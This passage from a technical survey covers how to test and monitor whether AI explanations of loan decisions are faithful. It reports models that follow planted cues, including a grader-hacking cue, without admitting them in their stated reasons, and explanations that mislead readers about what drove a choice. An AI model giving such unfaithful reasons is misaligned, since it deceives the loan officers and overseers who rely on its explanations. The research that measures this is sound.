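These rates describe the chain of thought, which the loan officer may never see. With a cruder keyword search, Young found the cue in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but a short answer omits most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show suppression. Whatever the cause, if the officer sees only the final answer, testing the chain of thought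 doesn't measure the quality of the explanation the officer reads.

A model that mentioned the professor whenever the prompt contained one would also score 100% on the mention rate, but readers could not tell from its explanations whether the professor had made any difference. The tester should therefore also count how often the model credits a cue that changed nothing. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, address this problem by asking the model whether its answer would change without the cue. They include cases where the cue merely agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway.

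A smaller problem is that some answers may have switched by chance. Young ran each prompt once, and on a hard question almost any rewording might change the answer. Repeating each prompt would show how often the answer switches without a cue.

Cue tests work only on models that follow the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models follow cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. The models in Young's study still switched to the suggested answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average, although the cues were blunt. Good results on planted cues may also not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted cues but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

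Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that models also give unfaithful reasons without planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. If it answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", something other than the two arguments probably determined the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

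### Changing the stated reasoning

Another approach is to edit the model's stated reasons and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). According to Young, they cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

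Suppose the lender's model writes "The applicant has a late payment and a short history, so I recommend refusal", and the tester changes "a late payment" to "no late payments". If the recommendation switches to approval, it depends on the text. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have used the application to correct the tester's mistake. The test counts both as low fidelity, even though the lender would want the model to correct the mistake.

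Passing the edit test is ambiguous too. Suppose the broker's note sways the model, which then writes an argument about income and bases its approval on that argument. Editing the argument changes the answer, so the explanation passes, but it would fail the cue test because it leaves out the note. The edit test shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not what led the model to write that text.

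*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) presents a method that changes the model instead of the text. According to Young, the method makes the model unlearn a reasoning step and checks whether its prediction changes. Unlearning the step should make it harder for the model to fill it in from memory.

Explanations that come after the answer need a different version of the edit test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the model edits its explanation to support another answer. The tester then gives the model the original question and the edited explanation in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that accepts whatever is in its prompt would always pass, so the test may measure how suggestible the model is and provide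 little evidence about how it reached its first answer.

Dhaini and colleagues also use a measure that averages three scores. One score checks whether questions generated from the explanation can be answered from it, and any self-contained text would do well on this. The averaged measure and the edit test gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations. Some of this conflict arises because the study counted only the top quarter on the averaged measure as faithful. If the edit test passed 70% of explanations, for example, the results would have to conflict for at least 45%.

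Dhaini and colleagues put explanations into prompts as worked examples and measured the change in accuracy for four models on six benchmarks. This change is the study's main score, and it doesn't measure fidelity. On a test of Boolean logic, average accuracy was 67.1% with examples that had no explanations and 87.7% when the model's own explanations were added. But the models wrote these explanations for the correct answers to questions they had got wrong, so the explanations don't explain any decision the models had made.

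Picking the explanations with the highest fidelity scores raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average, compared with picking at random. On a sarcasm test, picking those with the lowest edit-test scores raised it by 11 points. These results may help people who write prompts, but they are not evidence about whether the reasons shown to a loan officer are faithful.

### Predicting answers to related questions

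A faithful explanation of one decision should help a reader predict others. Suppose the lender's language model follows the old formula, so it refuses our applicant because of the late payment and the short history together. A reader who knows about the refusal has to predict the decisions for the three applicants who each differ from ours in one feature. The model refuses the one without debt and approves the other two. A reader with no explanation, who expects similar applicants to get the same result, would be right about one of the three.

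Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement with normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

| Reason given for the refusal | Correct predictions | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| The late payment together with the short history | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| The late payment | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |
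| The score was too low | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| The high debt | 0 of 3 | −0.5 |

The empty reason, "The score was too low", gets zero because it doesn't help the reader. Blaming the debt scores below zero because it leads the reader to the wrong prediction for all three applicants.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which the major laboratories have since replaced. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Both came from existing data, which avoids the impossible cases that deleting a feature can create. Five language models acted as readers.

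The explanations helped the readers predict every model. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. Averaged over models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Part of the shortfall arises because some models answer inconsistently. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, but a reader who always predicted its most likely answer could have reached at most 77.8%.

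Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so it killed the men both times. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. An average NSG can hide such cases, so an operator should report the share of misleading explanations separately.

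Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, much as the exchange test swaps explanations between cases. The average NSG for each family was between 30.2% and 35.9% with the model's own explanations and between 28.0% and 33.2% with borrowed ones. Borrowed explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had no access to the workings of the model being explained. Models that agree on an answer may well share reasons, so a borrowed explanation can be true of both. But most of the gain doesn't require an explanation to contain anything specific to the model it explains. An NSG should therefore be compared with the one from borrowed explanations, for the same reason that comprehensiveness needs a random control.

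Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this when they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The tasks differ and the second result covers only small models, so the question remains open. A lender doesn't need to settle it, because an explanation that predicts the model's decisions is useful wherever the information came from.

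The score also depends on the reader. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), both people and models predict a model's behavior before and after seeing its explanation. A lender could run the same test with a few loan officers to check whether its model readers are a reasonable substitute for people.

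### Using a second model as the grader

A second language model can grade each explanation by reading it alongside the application and the decision. This requires no experiments and takes little enough compute to run on every decision. But the grader sees only what the loan officer sees, so it can judge whether the reasons would justify the decision but not whether they produced it. If the first model refused someone because of a postcode and wrote a sensible paragraph about debt, the grader would probably approve the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge fidelity by looking at an explanation also applies to a language model.

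Graders can disagree even when it is clear what to look for. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares three graders on the same 10,276 cases from the cue test. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the cue. A panel of three models, which judged only the cases the search did not flag, raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case independently and classified 69.7% as acknowledging the cue.

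The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, where the search and panel together passed 97.3% of 2,034 cases and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of cases, which sounds better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect from two unrelated graders with the same pass rates, which is 53.7%. Kappa is therefore only 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Kappa for the grader-hacking cue is 0.42.

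In 883 cases the search and panel passed an explanation that Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and in two cases the reverse happened. The keyword search accepts any mention of the cue, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on it. For example, a chain of thought might contain a remark that the professor favours B, followed by a statement that the problem will be worked out independently, and then the answer B. This text mentions the cue but denies that it affected the answer, even though the model answered differently without it. Young doesn't call either standard correct, but testing for dependence is better for a loan officer who needs to know what drove a decision.

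The choice of grader can also change which model looks best. The search and panel ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve models, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked it seventh. A lender that compared suppliers using published scores from different graders might choose the wrong supplier.

Validating a grader requires cases where an experiment has established what changes the model's behaviour. Agreement with human raters would not be enough, because the raters may be rewarding plausibility too. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE that produces experimentally tested cases from real conversations. It looks for unexpected behaviour, and an investigating model then edits the prompt to find the cause.

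In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short function could return. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", so the original names had caused most of the errors.

CHIVE turns each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. The investigator also writes an explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because even a compelling explanation may be partly wrong.

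They use the claims to evaluate tools and train models, but the claims could also validate a grader. The false ones are especially useful because the investigator found each one promising enough to test, so a grader that rewards plausibility would give many of them high marks. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 and yields up to four claims, so 250 investigations would give a lender up to 1,000 claims for about $250 to $500. The claims should come from the lender's own loan applications, because a grader that does well on programming questions may do badly on loans. This method only works for behaviour that someone can change by editing the prompt.

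### Labels for internal features

Other explanations describe what happens inside the language model. At each word, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Another language model then reads passages where a feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "missed credit-card payments".

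The standard way to score a label is to test how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. A judge, usually another language model, uses the label to mark the passages where the feature should be active. The tester then compares these marks with the real activations by measuring recall, the share of active passages that the judge marked, and precision, the share of marked passages where the feature was active.

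Over-general labels are the main form of degeneracy here. Suppose a feature is active in 10 of 100 passages, all about missed credit-card payments, and its label is just "money". A judge using that label marks all ten, so recall is 100%. If the other 90 passages come from random web pages and only two mention money, precision is 10 out of 12, or 83%. If they come from loan applications, all 90 concern money, so the judge marks them too and precision falls to 10%. The second test is what matters to a lender. A tester should therefore include inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones.

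The exchange test can also help detect labels that are too broad. If "money" predicts the features for mortgages and salaries as well as it predicts the feature it was written for, it doesn't distinguish between them. But a broad label is correct when the feature itself is broad. It will then predict well even when tested on similar passages, because the feature will be active in those too.

A label can predict a feature's activity perfectly and still not explain the model's answer. The feature for missed payments may be active whenever an application mentions one, even if the model ignores it when it decides. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of internal activity help to explain behaviour. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim from CHIVE and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It did this with and without the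 help of three tools:

- Sparse autoencoders, which gave it the labels of the 15 most active features at each word it chose.
- Natural-language autoencoders, which write a free-form description of an activation.
- Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools helped the predictor make better predictions for either of the two models studied. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave the same result, and so did an overnight attempt by another model to find better prompts and settings. The tools changed individual predictions, but cases where they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information offset the cases where they helped.

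The likely reason is that the descriptions usually covered both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. Natural-language autoencoders stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. In the loan example, a reader would learn that the model had represented "late payment" and "refusal", which is already clear from the application and the decision.

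Earlier studies that found these kinds of tools useful tested them on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk, such as a secret word. The secret word stands out among the active concepts because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested a cause, and found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

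This result doesn't show that the labels were wrong. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would almost amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test also covers only behaviour that a prompt edit can explain, whereas developers most want these tools for questions that prompt edits can't answer. Still, a lender that showed its loan officers a list of active features would have little evidence that the list helps them understand a decision.

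### How much the features leave out

Even accurate labels describe only the part of the activation that the features capture. The rest is the reconstruction error. If x is the activation and x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, one common measure of the unexplained share is

unexplained share = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Suppose an activation is (4, 3, 1) and the features reconstruct it as (4, 3, 0). The squared error is 1 and the squared length of the activation is 26, so 3.8% is unexplained. Even with an error this small, the features leave out what matters if the model's decision depends on the third number.

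Researchers can check more directly by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and seeing whether it still gives the same answers. They can go further by building a replacement model, in which features perform some of the original's calculations. In 2025, Anthropic used this kind of model to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. These graphs describe the replacement model, so they explain the original only to the extent that the two work in the same way.

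Two models can give the same output for a case and still work differently. If we replace the loan formula with its best linear approximation, both models reject our applicant. Without the late payment, the real model would approve the applicant, but the replacement would still reject them. A tester who checked only the original case would see matching outputs and accept an explanation that gives the applicant bad advice.

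The remedy is to test the replacement's predictions on the original model. If the graph shows that a refusal depends on the feature for late payments, the tester switches that feature off in the original model and checks whether the refusal changes as predicted. This requires access to the model's internals, so a lender that can only send prompts to a rented model can't run the check. It can still run the cue and prediction tests on the reasons its loan officers read.

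## Tracking explanation quality after deployment

An explainer that passes every fidelity test before launch can still fail later. A loan officer may read its explanations for years while the applicants, the economy and the lender's software change. The model's accuracy can fall, different features can start to receive high attributions, and the explanations can stop describing the model accurately. Any of these can happen without the others, so monitoring one doesn't reliably detect the rest.

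### Accuracy, attributions and fidelity

The loan model, s = 2D + 3(L and H) with refusals above 2.5, can show each change on its own.

Suppose the economy improves, and people with a late payment (L) and a short history (H) start to repay their loans. The model still refuses them, so its accuracy falls. The attributions stay the same and remain faithful, because the model refuses these people for the same reasons as before.

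Suppose that half of all applicants have a late payment and half have a short history. At first the two are unrelated, so a quarter of applicants have both. Later the mix of applicants changes, and the people with late payments are the same people who have short histories. Refusals rise from 25% to 50% of applications, and the average Shapley values of L and H double from 0.375 to 0.75, which is attribution drift. The model may be as accurate as before, and each applicant's explanation is still as faithful.

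Finally, suppose the lender updates the model to s = D + 4(L and H), but the explainer still queries a copy of the old one. The lender still refuses exactly the same people, so accuracy doesn't change. The attributions don't change either, because they come from the old formula. The officer reads 2, 1.5 and 1.5 for our applicant, but the correct values are now 1, 2 and 2, so debt (D) appears to be the main reason when it contributes the least.

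| What changed | Accuracy | Average attributions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants would now repay | Falls | Same | Same |
| L and H occur together more often | May stay the same | Change | Same for each applicant |
| The explainer queries an old model | Same | Same | Falls |

Accuracy is also slow to measure. The lender has to wait months or years to see who repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) separates monitoring before the true outcomes are available from monitoring afterwards, and uses attributions for the first. Much of the interest in attribution drift comes from this lack of outcome data. Fidelity tests don't need outcomes either, so a lender could run them from the first day.

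Monitoring practice has focused on data and decisions. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey, describes activities such as drift detection, data validation, fairness monitoring and estimating accuracy before outcomes are known. The metrics in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, include error rates and statistical distances between old and new data. A lender could do all of this well and still fail to detect the outdated copy.

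### Amazon's alert for attribution drift

Amazon launched SageMaker Model Monitor, a commercial service, in December 2019 to detect changes in data, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021). A year later, Amazon connected it to SageMaker Clarify, which estimates Shapley values, so that customers could also monitor attribution drift. Nigenda and colleagues present attribution drift as an early sign that accuracy may be falling, and do not claim that monitoring it tests the explanations.

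AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a page of the product's documentation, explains the measure with an invented college-admission model.

| Feature | Average attribution in training | Average attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average (GPA) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The monitor compares the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure best known from search engines:

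NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th by attribution in training, and f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th by attribution in live data. In both sums, a(f) is the feature's attribution in training. The logarithm gives less weight to lower ranks, with divisors of 1, 1.585 and 2 for the first three.

In the training order, iDCG is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The live order puts class rank first and the SAT score last, so DCG is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715. NDCG is DCG divided by iDCG, or 0.69. Clarify raises an alert when NDCG is below 0.90, so this change triggers one.

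The live attributions enter the calculation only through their order. With the same training values, we can try some other changes.

| Change in the live data | SAT score | GPA | Class rank | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's example | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Top two swap | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.93 | No |
| Bottom two swap | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.94 | No |
| All nearly equal | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.00 | No |

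In the second row, the model's leading reason has changed. In the third, class rank was almost irrelevant and now has ten times its former attribution. A degenerate explainer that spread attributions almost evenly might produce the last row, which gets a perfect score because the order is unchanged.

The live order in Amazon's example is a complete reversal, which produces the largest drop possible with these training values. If the training attributions had been 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, a complete reversal would score 0.94, and no reordering could trigger the alert. A threshold that is strict for a model with one dominant feature is therefore useless for a model whose features matter about equally.

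NDCG also misses a change in the loan example. If half of all applicants have high debt, D has an average attribution of 1. When the averages for L and H double from 0.375 to 0.75, D still ranks first, so NDCG stays at 1.00 even though refusals double.

When the alert fires, the operator still has to find out which features' attributions changed. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that the job combines all the features into one score for each of the model's output labels, so the violation record has no field for a feature. The record's wording can also mislead. A sample entry says that a score of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9", when the problem is that the score is below 0.9.

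Nigenda and colleagues evaluate adaptive retraining, the overhead of data capture and bias alerts, but they don't test the 0.90 threshold for attributions. It seems best to treat the threshold as a default that customers would have to check against their own models.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. The cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026) lists Clarify as closing to new customers on the same date. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* points customers to a combination of open-source monitoring code, dashboards and Amazon's general alerting service.

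### Detecting shifts in whole explanations

Averages hide much of what happens to individual explanations. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) instead compute attributions for individual cases, both held-out cases from the training period and new ones. They then train a second model, the detector, to tell from an attribution alone which group it came from. If the detector can't do better than guessing, the explanations haven't shifted.

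They measure the detector with AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new explanation as more likely to be new than a random old one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the loan example, the share of applicants with attributions of 1.5 for both L and H rises from 25% to 50%. The best possible detector has an AUC of 0.625, so it would detect a change that NDCG misses.

The method avoids needless alarms about features the model doesn't use. If applicants' surnames became longer, an input monitor would raise an alarm. But the loan model doesn't use surnames, so their Shapley value stays at zero and the explanations don't shift.

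Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with other monitors, including NDCG. In one experiment, they created data in which two features gradually became correlated while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. In another, they applied an income model to data with a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's reading and the true size of the shift.

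| Monitor | Two features become correlated | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Change in the predictions (Wasserstein distance) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Change in each input (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

NDCG performs badly, as its formula suggests it would. Monitoring the model's predictions works almost as well as monitoring the explanations, and it doesn't require an explainer. Even without any of these tools, the lender would notice that refusals had doubled.

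The stronger argument for monitoring explanation shift is that it helps locate a change. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. California had shifted least and Puerto Rico most. The detector relied mainly on place of birth to recognise the Puerto Rican explanations, so an operator could start by investigating that feature. Explanations can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, for example when one feature's contribution rises as another's falls by the same amount.

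The method can't detect the first change in our table, where refused applicants would now repay, because neither the inputs nor the model has changed. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method can't predict a loss of accuracy. It also doesn't measure fidelity. Either a fault in the explainer or a new kind of applicant might set off the detector, and it wouldn't detect an explainer that queries an old model.

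### Tracing errors to features

Once the true outcomes are known, an explainer can attribute the model's error, instead of its prediction, to the input features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) does this with TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees.

Suppose the lender approves our applicant despite the score of 5, and the loan goes so well that analysts decide a score of 2 would have been right. The squared error is (5 − 2)² = 9. For the reference applicant, who has none of the features, the error against the same target is (0 − 2)² = 4, so the three features add 5 to the error. Averaging over the six orders, as before, attributes 2.5 of this increase to the late payment (L), 2.5 to the short history (H) and none to debt (D), even though debt contributes most to the score.

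Lundberg and colleagues tested the idea on hospital records, using a model that predicts how long a procedure will take. The data covered 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and used the next three years to simulate deployment.

To imitate a common kind of software bug, they first mixed up two operating rooms: in the last third of the data, room 6 carried room 13's label and room 13 carried room 6's. The model's overall error looked normal, but the share of the error due to the room 6 feature jumped at the moment of the swap.

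The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced deliberately. Soon after the deployment period began, the error due to the general-anaesthesia feature spiked, which the researchers traced to a temporary configuration fault in the records system. A feature that marks atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, improved predictions at first but gradually began to make them worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the relevant procedures took.

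These are good results, since both faults were real. An operator monitoring 2,185 plots would see some jump by chance, but the atrial-fibrillation trend was far too strong to be chance (P = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹). The larger obstacle for a lender is the wait for outcomes, whereas a hospital knows the same day how long an operation took. Koebler, Decker and colleagues try to avoid this wait in *Towards Explanatory Model Monitoring* by estimating the change in performance and attributing the estimate to features, so the result depends on the estimate as well as on the explainer.

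Attributing a model's errors to features can help engineers find what is wrong with the model or its data. This method assumes that the explainer is faithful, and a faulty explainer would lead engineers to investigate the wrong feature.

### Steady attributions and rising errors

Monitoring attributions alone can miss a large rise in a model's errors. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) show this in *FMMO* using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They trained a random forest to predict reoffending, then altered the age and race features in the test data without retraining the model. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly flagged rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the other group. The model's attributions stayed largely stable, and age was not among the five features with the highest attributions before or after the change.

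Zafar and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of fidelity, and they are right, because the attributions still described what the model did with the altered data. An auditor would have been wrong to take the attributions' stability as evidence that the model was sound, because attributions don't measure that.

Their remedy is to combine several monitors and call for an audit if any raises an alarm. Two come from the open-source library NannyML. One detects changes in the joint distribution of the inputs, and the other estimates the model's performance from its own confidence. The researchers added comparisons of the top-ranked features, both in the attributions and in a decision tree fitted to imitate the model.

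This system called for an audit in all 22 conditions that Zafar and colleagues report. But every condition contained drift, so the experiment can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm. One of the 22 was a random forest for German credit data, whose performance was 75.70% on their measure both before and after the drift. They acknowledge the risk of alert fatigue. A monitor that always calls for an audit is of little use to a lender with a small team.

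None of these monitors compares an explanation with the model's behaviour. NannyML's two components cover the inputs and the estimated performance, and skshift, the package that Mougan and colleagues released, detects shifts in explanations. A lender that wants to track fidelity would probably have to schedule the tests itself.

### Fidelity over time in fraud data

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) directly measures the fidelity of explanations as data change. The study uses IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online card transactions, some of them fraudulent. Ozechi sorted the transactions by time, trained a model on the first 60%, and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions each.

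The model is an isolation forest, which finds unusual cases by repeatedly splitting the data at random points on random features. A transaction that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high anomaly score. The explainer, ExIFFI, follows a transaction down these splits and credits the feature used at each one, giving more credit when the split leaves the transaction in a much smaller group.

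Ozechi first checked what kind of drift the data contained. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution than in training. Two tests found no sign that the relationship between the features and fraud had changed. The drift therefore seems to have been mainly in the inputs, although the tests could have missed a change in that relationship.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi took the five features with the highest attributions for a transaction, replaced them with their medians from the training period, and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score:

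relative change = |score after − score before| / |score before|

If the explanation names features that matter, replacing them should cause a large change. The change was 12 to 24 times as large as when Ozechi replaced the same number of random features, depending on how many were replaced, so the explainer was clearly finding some features that matter. Ozechi also trained a separate forest on each of the four windows and ran every forest on all four windows.

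| Trained on | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% of the data | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

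Ozechi concludes that fidelity declines under drift and needs its own monitoring. The first row fits this, since the original model's figure falls in every window.

Every forest has its highest figure on window 1, whichever window it was trained on, and the forest trained on window 4 (the last row) has its lowest figure on window 4. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations decay as data moves away from the training period, because each forest should then do best near its own window. A simpler reading is that something about the transactions in window 1 made scores move more when the features changed.

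The loan model shows how this can happen without any loss of fidelity. Replacing the late payment lowers a refused applicant's score by 3. That is 100% of the score for someone without debt, who scores 3, and 60% for our applicant, who has debt and scores 5. If the share of refused applicants with debt rises from half to all, the average relative change falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, even though the model, the explainer and the accuracy of each explanation stay the same.

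The study doesn't show a loss of fidelity that detection metrics would miss, either. Between windows 1 and 4, the original model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, a much bigger drop than the 9.1% in fidelity. Ozechi says that the two fell together, but then concludes that detection metrics don't reveal a loss of fidelity. That may be true in general, as the lender's outdated copy illustrates, but these data aren't evidence for it.

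The attributions barely changed. The top five features' share went from 0.18 to 0.17, and the rank correlation between consecutive windows was above 0.8, so a monitor for attribution drift would probably not have raised an alert. The five features in the test also account for less than a fifth of the total attribution, so even a faithful list of five leaves out most of it.

Ozechi acknowledges that the study covers only one dataset, one kind of model and one explainer. These limits matter because there is so little other evidence. Lundberg and colleagues replayed old hospital records, Zafar and colleagues mostly altered their data artificially, and Nigenda and colleagues describe a deployed service that monitors attributions. None of them tracked the fidelity of explanations that people were relying on at the time. How often and how quickly fidelity fails in live systems remains unknown.

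A lender can avoid the ambiguity in Ozechi's figures by running each fidelity test on both a fixed set of old applications and a fresh sample of live ones. If the results on the fixed set move by more than sampling error, something in the model or the explainer has changed. If only the live results move, the applicants have changed, which can matter to the officer even though the model and explainer are the same. In the loan example, explanations have an infidelity of 9/7 for applicants with both L and H and 0 for everyone else. When the share with both doubles, average infidelity doubles from 0.32 to 0.64, and the officer sees the less faithful explanations twice as often.

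### Explanations after a model update

Ozechi's other experiment tested what happens if a team updates the model but keeps using explanations from the old one. For each window, Ozechi trained a new forest on all the data up to that point. Ozechi then replaced the five features listed in the old model's explanation and, separately, the five listed in the new model's explanation, and compared the effects on the new model's score.

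| Window | New model's own explanation | Old model's explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.0270 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.0407 | 0.0291 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.0407 | 0.029 | 0.72 |

The old explanations had about three-quarters of the effect of the new ones and roughly 14 to 16 times the effect of random features, so they were less precise but still useful. Both explanations were tested on the same model and the same transactions, so changed inputs are less likely to explain this gap than the 9.1% decline.

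The gap doesn't grow, though, so drift is a doubtful cause. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so two forests trained on identical data would also disagree to some extent about the top five features. This could explain part of the missing quarter. Comparing two such forests would show how much, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

How poorly an old explanation fits the updated model depends on what the update changed, so three-quarters is not a general rule. When our lender changes its formula to s = D + 4(L and H), the old explanation's leading reason is debt, and removing it lowers the new score by 1. Removing either of the new leading reasons lowers the score by 4, so the ratio is 0.25.

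The additivity check can catch an outdated explainer, but only if it runs on many cases. Our applicant scores 5 under both formulas, so the old attributions still add up and the check passes. For an applicant with only a late payment and a short history, the old attributions add up to 3 but the live score is 4, so the check fails.

Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every model update when people need an accurate account of current decisions. This is sound advice for the new model's decisions but would be a mistake for past ones. If an applicant contests a refusal from last year, an explanation generated from the new model would not explain that refusal. The explanation on file still describes last year's model, as long as the lender can show which model that was and run it again.

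The supplier of a language model may update it without the lender knowing. The fixed set of cases still works for written reasons, although attributions and NDCG don't apply to them. The lender can repeat the same cue tests every month, running each prompt several times, and check whether the stated reasons mention the cue more or less often than before.

### What to record

To investigate any of this later, the lender must be able to reproduce an explanation exactly. The score and attributions in an audit file aren't enough, because the attributions also depend on the reference input and the random sample. A usable log records the following for each explanation.

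| Entry | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Case identifier, time, model input and score | Matching the explanation to the decision and, later, to the outcome |
| Version of the model that decided, and of the copy the explainer queried | Finding explanations of the wrong model |
| Version and settings of the explainer | Separating a software change from a change in the model |
| Reference input | Recomputing the attributions and checking that they add up |
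| Random seed and number of samples | Separating sampling noise from a real change |
| The explanation as the reader saw it | Finding errors introduced by rewording or shortening |
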